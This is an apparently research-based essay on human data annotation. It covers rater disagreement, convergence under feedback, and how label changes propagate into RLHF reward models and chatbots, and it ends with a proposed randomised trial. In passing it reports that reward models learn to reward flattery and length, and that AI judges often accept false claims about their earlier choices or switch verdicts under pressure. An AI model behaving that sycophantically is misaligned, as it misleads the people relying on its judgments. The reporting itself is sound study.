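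### Why raters disagree

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams. It traces annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Problems that look the same in the labels often need different remedies. To judge whether convergence is an improvement, an employer mainly needs to distinguish disagreement caused by carelessness, by different readings of the instructions, and by different values or experience.

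Disagreement caused by carelessness has no value, so raters who become more alike by taking more care are improving. But raters can also agree more often without being careful. If 90% of posts are harmless, a rater who marks every post harmless will agree 90% of the time with a colleague who labels every post correctly.

Raters can read the same item differently when the instructions leave a gap. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One rater may label "Berlin" as a place and another as an organisation, because the city's name stands for a government. Labels improve if the raters settle on the reading the employer needs. But if they settle on a more popular reading that the employer didn't intend, they agree more often and produce more wrong labels. Rewriting the instruction is safer than telling raters how often their colleagues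 chose "place".

It can be hard to tell whether inconsistent labels come from careless annotators or vague instructions. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, imagine researchers who ask for labels that "represent a good output from a chatbot" without further explanation. Annotators can only guess what the researchers want, so their labels are inconsistent. Some may even consult ChatGPT because they think this is how to find good chatbot answers. A manager who sees only the results could easily blame lazy workers.

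Raters with different values may disagree even when they are careful and understand the instructions. If the employer wants to know what people find offensive, and two raters disagree about a joke about religion, neither is wrong. Making them agree destroys information without making any label more accurate. Differences in experience are less clear-cut, because some raters know things that others don't. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, describe annotators who mistake harmless banter for hate speech because they don't know how the speakers' community talks. Labels improve if these annotators learn from raters who do know, but get worse if the raters who know give in to the majority.

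An employer shouldn't assume that carelessness causes most disagreement over offensive language. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study that distinguished four causes (sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity) and found that subjectivity was the main one. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label just under 3,000 Reddit comments for toxic implications. They found that many of the apparent disagreements were defensible alternative interpretations.

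### One rule or each rater's own view

An employer can decide in advance which kind of disagreement it wants to keep. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the employer has written into the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A social media company would choose this to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, so the labels work like a very detailed survey. This suits a researcher who studies how people differ about hate speech.

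To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
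|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, as Cohen's kappa does for two. Detailed guidelines made the annotators agree far more. The short definition did not, and the annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own view, probably because they fell back on their own opinions. The experiment measured only agreement, so it can't show whether the guidelines classified posts sensibly.

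The meaning of a report on a rater's patterns also depends on whether raters are applying a rule or giving their own views. When they apply a rule, a disagreement needs attention because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. A rater who flags 30% of posts when the rule calls for 20% has something to correct. If the employer asked for the rater's own view, 30% may be that view, and a report that presents it as too high will bias the survey. Raters still make mistakes when giving their own views, but without a correct answer, an employer can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual belief.

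Few projects fit either approach perfectly. Even guidelines as long as the 300 pages that a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in 2021 can't settle every case, so annotators always have to use some personal judgment. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize projects that never choose an approach, because the resulting labels neither apply one belief consistently nor show how beliefs vary.

### What convergence does to the group's error

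When several raters score the same item, an employer often uses their average. The error of that average follows a simple identity, where x_i is one rater's score, m the average of the scores and T the true value:

(m − T)² = average of (x_i − T)² − average of (x_i − m)²

The squared error of the average score equals the raters' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. This is because each rater's error is the difference between their score and the group average (x_i − m) plus the error of that average (m − T). Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero across raters because differences from an average always sum to zero.

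Suppose the true value is 50 and four raters give 40, 50, 60 and 70. Each then moves halfway to the group's average of 55.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 47.5, 52.5, 57.5, 62.5 |
| Average squared error of the raters | 150 | 56.25 |
| Variance | 125 | 31.25 |
| Squared error of the average | 25 | 25 |

The raters agree more, and their individual error falls by almost two-thirds. But their average is still 55, so the group's error has not changed. The rater who started at exactly 50 has become less accurate.

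Whether this improves the labels depends on how many raters label each item. If the employer pays for only one label per item, from one of these four people, the label's expected squared error drops from 150 to 56.25. An employer who averages all four labels gains no accuracy, even though every measure of agreement improves.

The group's error does change if some raters move more than others. If only the two lowest raters move halfway, the average rises to 57.5 and its squared error more than doubles, to 56.25. If only the two highest move halfway, the average falls to 52.5 and the squared error to 6.25. The group's error falls when the raters who are furthest off move, and rises when the more accurate ones do.

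### Estimates after people saw others' answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12 people. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and answered each question five times in a row. They earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers, but nothing for agreeing with others.

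For two of the questions, students saw only their own last answer before trying again. For two others, they also saw the group's average. For the remaining two, they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. The researchers varied which questions came with which information.

Students' answers became much more alike when they saw the average or the full set of the group's answers, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. When students saw only their own last answer, almost nothing changed. Among students who saw others' answers, the true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the researchers had to include about one more estimate on each side, on average, before the range contained it. Yet these students grew more confident than those who had not seen others' answers.

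The averages shown to students were often poor guides because a few huge guesses inflated them. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the students' first answers averaged 2,644. The researchers therefore measured the group's error with the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and came to 132 for this question. The group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to luck, since most students guessed too low and the inflated average happened to draw them upward. The groups also differed somewhat before students saw any information, since first answers varied more on the questions where students knew they would see nothing from others.

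Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individual students had become more accurate and that their confidence had risen along with their accuracy. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed that individual error had fallen but pointed out that, by the identity, it must fall whenever the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same. They worried that someone who consults the group afterwards would hear confident but still varied answers and conclude that the truth must lie somewhere in between, when it is often near the edge of the range.

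The two sides largely agree about the data. Farrell's point matters more when an employer buys one label per item, while Lorenz and colleagues' point matters more when an employer combines several labels and treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Later work suggests that the Zurich result doesn't always hold. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced it with a mathematical model and concluded that influence can help or harm, depending on how accurate and varied the group is at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better when members had equal influence, unless the first answers included a few wild guesses, in which case they did better when some members had more influence than others. Such guesses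 can't occur on a seven-point scale or in a choice between two answers, so the finding in favour of equal influence is probably the closer guide to labelling. Becker and Brackbill also report that influence reliably improves a group's judgment in decentralised networks, where nobody dominates. All these results come from estimates of numbers with a correct value, which many labelling tasks don't have.

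### How a colleague average becomes a target

A report might read, "Your average score was 62. Other raters' average was 55." It contains no instruction, but the rater can see a seven-point gap and can close it only by giving lower scores. *A normative theory of luck* gives two general reasons why people conform. They may believe that others know better, or feel uncomfortable standing out. A paid rater may also suspect that the employer will stop sending work to people with unusual scores.

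An average seems to exert a stronger pull than the separate answers behind it. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, had 216 people, in groups of 12, estimate 42 quantities before and after seeing between one and eleven answers from their group. Some saw the separate answers, and others saw only their average and how many answers it combined. The researchers measured influence with this formula, applied to the logarithms of the estimates:

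second estimate = (1 − S) × first estimate + S × average of the others

An S of 0 means the person ignored the others, and an S of 1 means they adopted the average. People gave more weight to a single average than to the separate answers. That weight rose with the number of answers in the average, but levelled off at around three to five. Their accuracy improved by about the same amount whether they saw the average or the separate answers. The colleagues' average in a report may therefore influence raters strongly even if the team is small, and it hides how much the colleagues disagree.

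If the employer reports only "Your average score was 62", without a comparison, the rater has nothing to move toward. The Zurich students who saw only their own last answer were in a similar position, and their answers hardly converged. However, they saw one answer to one question, while a report summarises many labels. The drawback of leaving out the comparison is that a figure with no target seldom makes anyone more accurate, as the baseball experiments found.

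Raters who see only their own figures can still become more alike if they all compare themselves with the same imagined ideal. Suppose three raters learn that they chose the longer answer in 58%, 65% and 72% of pairs. If each decides that a fair person would choose it half the time, all three will move toward 50%. An employer who wants raters to apply a rule can keep them from drifting toward colleagues' figures or an imagined ideal by comparing each rater with expert labels made under that rule.

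### Workers who talk to each other

Colleagues can exchange reasons as well as numbers, and reasons can change the group's answer. Ho and Yin (2018) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Working in Pairs*. Workers identified dogs in photographs as Siberian huskies or malamutes (388 workers), copied licence plates (382) or transcribed short audio clips (250). For some tasks, two workers first answered separately, then saw each other's answers, chatted for two minutes and could revise their answers.

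Each worker did two tasks with a partner and four alone. The researchers randomly varied whether the paired tasks came first or last and didn't tell workers the order, so people who disliked chatting had no more reason to quit one version than the other.

In all three kinds of work, workers made fewer errors after a chat than workers who did the same tasks alone. On the dog photographs, workers who had talked were wrong on about 10% of images, compared with about 20% for a majority vote of many independent workers. Their combined answer improved too, unlike that of the four raters who moved halfway to their average. In the chat logs, workers explained what they had noticed, such as how a speaker pronounced a word, and a partner who had missed it could check, which may be why errors fell. Knowing that they would face a partner made little difference by itself, and improved workers' answers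 before the chat only in the audio task.

The improvement did not last once workers were on their own. In the two tasks after the paired ones, they did no better than workers who hadn't yet talked to anyone. Ho and Yin then tried to make the improvement last, using a task in which workers judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient.

| What workers had before working alone | Workers | Better when alone? |
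|---|---|---|
| Chats, then tasks on the same topic | 386 | No |
| Chats and expert explanations, then random tasks | 432 | No |
| Chats and expert explanations, then tasks on the same topic | 334 | Yes |

A further experiment gave all 494 workers the expert explanations but had only some of them chat. Afterwards, workers who had chatted made errors in 27.3% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations therefore probably produced the lasting gain. Two workers might agree that peanut butter has more protein than a banana without learning the general point about nuts that they would need for the next pair of meals. Workers had only two short chats, though, and longer contact might teach more.

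Workers can exchange reasons without meeting. Ho and Yin describe a method by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers label an item, write down their reasons, read an argument for a different label and then reconsider. This greatly improved the labels. Chang and colleagues used a similar method and also kept the arguments to guide later workers. Both methods show workers an opposing argument, whereas their colleagues' average shows only that they are in the minority.

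*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) combined feedback reports with discussion. Small groups of annotators labelled 11,973 online comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. Every week they received figures on their previous week's work and discussed hard examples with a researcher. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was on average 0.248 higher than in similar data from ordinary crowdwork. For curiosity, it was 0.625, compared with 0.193 in the crowdwork data.

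These annotators had also passed interviews, earned an hourly wage and attended three training sessions, so the comparison can't show what the weekly figures contributed. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues warn that alpha does not reflect the quality of the labels. They also report that none of the annotators placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre. A group with a wider range of views might have agreed less about moral outrage, even after long discussion.

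### Consistent treatment and minority judgments

The best argument for convergence is that the people whose work or words are being judged get more consistent treatment. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, two annotators disagreed on about 26% of posts when they gave their own view, and on about 6% when they followed detailed guidelines. If a company removed posts based on raters' own views, one person's post could be taken down while an identical one stayed up because a different rater saw it. Written guidelines also let people challenge a rule they think is wrong, which they can't do when the standard is a rater's private one.

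The argument supports convergence on a rule that someone has chosen and can defend, but not on an average of colleagues' ratings, which merely reflects who is on the team. Suppose eight of ten raters flag 10% of posts as hateful, and the other two flag 40% because they recognise insults that the rest don't. If everyone moves halfway toward the average of 16%, the majority rises to 13% and the minority falls to 28%. The minority has moved four times as far as the majority, and the gap between them has halved.

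The imbalance could be even larger. *Crowd control* reports that people give an average more weight the further it lies from their own estimate, although some studies have found the opposite at large distances. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that after people learn one another's estimates, their answers can cluster around a biased value and give an impression of agreement.

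The employer may not notice the loss. If only the two raters in the minority would flag a post, it gets two votes out of ten before the report and perhaps none afterwards. The majority label is "not hateful" both times, but the record that a fifth of the raters objected is lost, along with anything a reward model might have learned from the split. Those objections may come disproportionately from particular groups. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic.

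Making raters too alike is harder to undo than leaving their labels too varied. An employer with varied labels can still take a majority vote later or apply a rule to the disputed items, but once raters have adjusted to one another, the employer can't recover what they would have said. Ho and Yin's procedure avoids this problem because each worker commits to an answer before seeing the partner's. An employer who stores those first answers has both the independent judgments and the revised ones. The influence of a report on past labels is harder to avoid, since it may affect every first answer the rater gives afterward.

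## What this implies for the human feedback that trains AI models

An employer who stores raters' first answers still has to choose which version of the labels to train a reward model on. If pattern feedback has changed those labels, it will also change the reward model and any chatbot tuned with it. Nobody knows by how much, because no published trial seems to have measured how people who compare AI answers choose after seeing a summary of their own earlier choices. The available evidence comes from similar experiments and from studies of how changes in labels affect reward models.

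### The closest experiments

The closest randomised experiments are in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants compared pairs of short routes through a simple computer game, in which a vehicle scored points along the way and for reaching its destination. The researchers wanted people to choose by one of two rules, favouring either the route that had earned more points so far or the route whose moves came closer to perfect play.

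In an experiment with 124 participants, some saw each route's figure under one of these rules while they chose. Nobody told them to use the figures, but their choices followed the rule more closely than a control group's did. Reward functions learned from their choices also led to near-perfect play more often. Another experiment, with ten people in each group, taught participants to work out the figures themselves. Their choices again moved toward the rule. For the points rule, though, this did not produce better training data, as the reward functions learned from those choices did comparatively poorly.

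In a follow-up, people learned a rule in one game and then compared routes in another. The points rule carried over, but the harder rule did not, and people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. The statistical tests treat each choice as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty when a group has only ten people.

These experiments are direct evidence that raters' training and the figures on their screens can change both their choices and the model trained on those choices. They are only indirect evidence about pattern feedback, because the figures described the routes, not the rater's own record. Lens model research would call these figures task information, which also worked in the baseball experiments. Participants also knew how the game was scored, while people who rate chatbot answers rarely have such a definite standard.

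*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing raters how they judge. The study had 30 crowdworkers rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, then mark the passages that had influenced them and explain how their own background had shaped the rating. One worker first called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilinguals. Others found the exercise upsetting or wrote as little as possible. The workers never saw statistics about their judgments. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that reflection can change a judgment, but not how often it does or whether the new judgment is better.

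Feedback from an employer can also change what people produce. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who wrote test conversations for chatbots at IBM over about a year. Annotators who dealt directly with the researchers wrote better conversations than those who received feedback through an intermediary, but they wrote fewer, with less variety. The direct group was also paid by the hour and the other by the task, so the feedback may not explain the difference.

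### Whether raters have stable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded preferences are answers people make up on the spot or give without holding any view, so a report on a rater's preferences may describe preferences the rater doesn't have. They searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

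The PluriHarms figure overstates unreliability because more than half of those pairs differed in how harmful they were. Among the 281 pairs with equivalent meanings, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. For PRISM, the researchers examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of them, as with a routine greeting. The 57% applies only to those inconsistent ratings, not to all ratings.

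In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority label for harm flipped on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the new labels may not be better. A rater who gives almost every prompt 100 will look consistent, so selecting for consistency may favour people who find everything harmful. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

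Stronger preferences may be more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day repeat test, people picked the same side again in 74% of the comparisons they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The test was small, so the difference could be chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences. Asking a more definite question may also make labels more stable. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings stayed stable when they saw the same pair much later in reverse order.

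A rater can have a stable pattern without having stable preferences. Suppose someone has a 65% chance of picking the longer answer in every pair, regardless of content. The share of longer answers they pick will stay near 65% from batch to batch, but if they see the same pairs again, they will repeat their choice in only about 55% of them (0.65² + 0.35²). A report of 65% would be accurate, and the remedy would be for the rater to read the answers. Patterns may also change during a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' judgment as they work. A report that treats such a change as a fixed trait would be misleading.

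### Whether raters would notice a wrong report

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed them an answer, presented as the one they had picked, and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. One participant, after choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

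The result doesn't prove that participants had no preference. They saw only one answer on the second page, and a switch counted as detected only if they wrote that they hadn't chosen that answer. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the switches. Choice blindness by itself also wouldn't spoil a dataset, because an ordinary labelling system records the first choice and doesn't swap it.

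Raters' failure to notice a switched choice matters more when the feedback describes their patterns. Raters who can't recognise a choice they made moments ago are unlikely to know whether they picked the longer answer in 65% of last month's pairs, so they may accept a wrong figure and invent reasons for it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a switched choice between faces later made choices consistent with it, so a mistaken report might create the habit it describes. An employer can reduce this risk by letting raters view the pairs behind each figure.

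Replacing people with AI judges brings similar problems. Wu tested fifteen AI models by falsely telling each that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine of them accepted this claim in at most 1.5% of cases. Some models relied on seeing their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly every false claim. When Wu instead told models that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

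### Which habits matter when raters compare answers

Much of the research on severity applies to scores. Constant severity doesn't affect which of two answers a rater prefers, so telling raters how severe they are is of little use if they only make comparisons. Severity does matter if a developer builds a comparison from two people's scores, because an answer that a strict rater scores 60 may be better than one that a lenient rater scores 70. A similar habit can affect how readily raters call an answer "much better" instead of "slightly better". The findings on thresholds also apply to yes-or-no safety labels, where harmful answers may be as rare as the melanomas in the skin cancer experiment.

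An attraction to length or a confident tone does not cancel, because the two answers differ in it. If b is the strength of a rater's attraction to length and L is an answer's length in hundreds of words, then

log-odds of choosing A = (r_A − r_B) + b × (L_A − L_B)

where r is the score the answer deserves. Suppose two answers are equally good, A is 200 words longer, and b is 0.2. The log-odds are 0.4, so the rater picks A about 60% of the time. Adding more raters doesn't help if they share the habit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which raters tended to choose longer answers, and one in which training greatly amplified a slight lean toward length in the data. It also reports that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted people's choices, which rewards flattery.

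The finding that raters need a target also applies to human feedback, and some projects have one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how the AI company OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also assessed applicants partly by whether they ranked answers as the researchers did. In such a project, a report can compare raters' judgments with the researchers' choices. No such standard exists if developers want raters' own views.

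### How agreement becomes reward

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters split more evenly when two answers are closer in quality. If a share p of raters choose A, the model can work backward to the gap in scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 70% of raters choose A, the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If seeing their colleagues' averages then makes the raters more alike and 90% choose A, the gap grows to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, even though the answers have not changed. The larger gap would be right if the raters had all noticed a factual error in B that some had missed before. If they had merely adopted the same taste, it would reflect their agreement rather than a greater difference in quality.

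The larger gap also affects the chatbot. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour while tuning it to earn high scores. In the standard version of this method, full tuning multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by 2.3, and a gap of 2.20 multiplies them by 9.

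If every gap in score between answers grew in proportion, the ranking of answers would stay the same and developers could offset the change with a stronger penalty. Convergence on one feature is harder to offset. Suppose correctness adds 1.5 points to an answer's score and being the longer answer adds 0.85. A long, wrong answer then trails a short, correct one by 0.65 and would win about 34% of comparisons. If convergence on length raises its value to 2.20, the long, wrong answer leads by 0.70 and wins about 67%.

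A developer could try to separate agreement from quality statistically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the underlying scores. In the example, this number could rise by a factor of 2.6 while the gap stays at 0.85. But the developer can estimate only the product of the two from the choices. To separate them, the developer needs raters who judged the same pairs without seeing a report.

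Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the damage. Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29, when 30% of labels were wrong.

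Wu found that reversing the choices in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing those in the 30% with the largest. This is worrying because raters who correct a habit will probably change their closest choices first. But Wu reversed all of those close choices, while a rater who reacts to a report on their habits would change only some, and some of the changes would be right.

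### Adjusting the data without telling the rater

Instead of asking raters to change, a developer can leave their labels alone and give some of them less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with data in which several people judged each pair. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate from everyone's votes which answer in each pair is better, or whether they tie.
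2. Estimate how often each rater gives the right verdict when A is better, when B is better and when they tie. The average of the three rates is the rater's reliability.
3. Estimate the better answers again, trusting reliable raters more, and repeat until the figures settle.
4. Train the chatbot, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

At the method's basic setting, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if five equally reliable raters agree on it and 0.51 if they split three to two. The method also drops pairs that it classifies as ties. In one dataset with 227 raters, the method raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%.

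The adjustment usually helped. The researchers combined it with DPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. On one automatic benchmark, the adjustment raised a Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Dropping the comparisons raters had said they were least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain from the adjustment. The second dataset didn't identify raters, so the researchers grouped its labels by their position in the records, and any gains there may have little to do with the reliability of individual people.

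The method's main weakness is that it judges raters' reliability by their agreement with an estimated consensus, without known answers to check against. If most raters favour length, the few who check the facts will look unreliable. The problem gets worse when raters converge. If a report on their judgment patterns turns a three-to-two split into a unanimous vote, the method gives that pair of responses more weight, whatever caused the change. Using known answers avoids the problem, as in the recalibration of blood cell labels.

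A developer can also look for suspicious labels instead of suspicious raters. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimated how individual labels affect the trained reward model and picked out 100 that seemed to reflect a preference for length. Four people who could not see the original labels judged 47 of these to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. For flattery, the figures were 55 and 33. About half of the flagged labels were therefore fine, so it would be safer to send them back for review than to delete them all.

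Silent corrections can go too far, as raters can. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods for removing length bias. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while some of the best current ones give them lower scores. The paper's target is that length should make no difference when correctness is the same, which is sensible for both developers and raters.

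The main advantage of silent adjustment is that developers can undo it. They can try several corrections, test each on items with known answers, and return to the original labels if none works. Because raters aren't told about the adjustment, they keep judging independently and can't overcorrect in response. But a formula can't add information that is missing from the labels, so if none of the raters noticed a false date, reweighting their labels won't reveal it.

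### What raters are owed, and who sends the report

The best practical argument for showing raters their own judgment patterns is that they can fix the cause of an error. A rater who learns that they have misunderstood an instruction can apply it correctly to every later pair. If the developer only gives that rater's labels less weight, it keeps paying for poor labels.

Raters also have an interest in knowing how an employer assesses them, especially if the assessment affects their pay or access to work. These assessments can be wrong, and Huang and colleagues found that most raters with extremely low reliability scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A worker who lost assignments because of such a score couldn't challenge it without knowing it existed. Raters may reasonably care less about a score used only to weight their labels in the training data.

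The same link to pay makes it harder for annotators to treat a report on their judgments as neutral information. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who avoid giving their own view because departing from the employer's instructions can lead to rejected payments and platform-wide penalties. Agreement between such workers may partly reflect what the employer pays for. The review doesn't measure the size of this effect, but it gives a reason to expect that "you chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs" will sound like a warning when it comes from whoever controls pay.

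Annotators can still judge honestly under some kinds of monitoring. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on incentives for people who compare AI answers, lists methods such as hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones, measuring agreement, and writing contracts that compare different raters' labels. Paying raters for correct answers to the hidden items rewards careful work, but paying them for agreement encourages them to guess what their colleagues will choose. If they also saw a report of their colleagues' average, they would know what to guess.

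An employer can be open about assessment without giving raters a personal report in the middle of the work. It can tell them at the start which statistics it keeps and what they affect, and let them see and dispute their own figures when the project ends. This suits projects that ask for raters' own views, where a report halfway through could bias the remaining answers. In projects where raters apply a set rule, earlier feedback makes more sense, preferably from a trainer who has no say over pay. If the employer also adjusts labels to correct for each rater's habits, it has to estimate those habits again after the report.

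### A trial that would separate the effects

A randomised trial could show which of these concerns matter in practice. Raters would first compare 200 pairs of answers under a written rule, such as "choose the more accurate answer and ignore length". The researchers would then assign them at random to one of five groups. A rater who had chosen the longer answer in 65% of pairs might see:

| Group | Message |
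|---|---|
| No feedback | A neutral notice that takes as long to read |
| General warning | "People tend to favour long answers." |
| Own pattern | "You chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs." |
| Own pattern with a standard | The same, plus "Experts chose it in 60% of these pairs." |
| Own pattern with colleagues' average | The same, plus "Other raters chose it in 54% of these pairs." |

Comparing raters who get a general warning with those who get no feedback would show the effect of raising the subject. Comparing raters who see their own pattern with those who get the general warning would show what a personal figure adds. The last two groups, one given the colleagues' average as a target and the other the experts' figure, would show whether a target helps and whether its source matters. To test the effect of the source, the two figures have to differ, or both groups would be aiming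 at the same number.

The researchers would then have everyone judge the same new pairs, and would bring some people back a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts. They would measure four outcomes.

**Accuracy on hidden checks.** The new pairs would include 100 in which the researchers had planted a factual error in one answer. The longer answer should be correct in half of them, so that researchers can count wrongly chosen long and short answers separately, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs. Checks that are too easy would show only that raters were paying attention, not that they judged well. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for example, raters gave the top similarity score to pairs of identical answers in 46 of 48 cases. Even good checks measure only whether raters catch the kinds of error that researchers can plant.

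Showing raters some pairs twice would test their consistency. Both showings have to come after the message, because a rater who changes an earlier choice in response to feedback is not being inconsistent. The order of the answers would be reversed the second time to expose raters who keep choosing the answer on the left.

Researchers would compare how much raters within each group differ in how often they pick the longer response, after removing the variation due to chance. If each rater judges 200 pairs and their rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the real spread between raters is about 4.9 points (√(6² − 3.5²)).

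**Accuracy of the trained reward model.** Researchers would train reward models on each group's labels for the same pairs, then test them all on separate pairs with known answers. Testing a model on its own group's labels would favor groups whose raters agree more, since a model that always predicts the majority choice matches 70% of the labels when 70% of raters agree and 90% when 90% do. Because accuracy can hide changes in the scores, experts should also judge the answers each model ranks highest, without knowing which group's labels it was trained on. A single model per group could reflect a few unusual raters, so researchers should divide each group into several teams and train a model on each team's labels.

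The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose raters' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 checks per rater, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point improvement, the researchers need about 2 × 2.8² × (6.6/3)², or 76 raters per group. If they compare each of the four messages with no feedback and use a stricter significance threshold to allow for the four comparisons, they need about 110 per group, or 550 across the five groups.

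The researchers could test the effect of pay in the same trial. They would truthfully tell a random half of each group that the employer will see their figures when it assigns future work, and the other half that it never will. If seeing colleagues' averages makes raters' labels more alike only when the employer sees the figures, the employer could reduce this convergence by not using the reports in decisions about pay.
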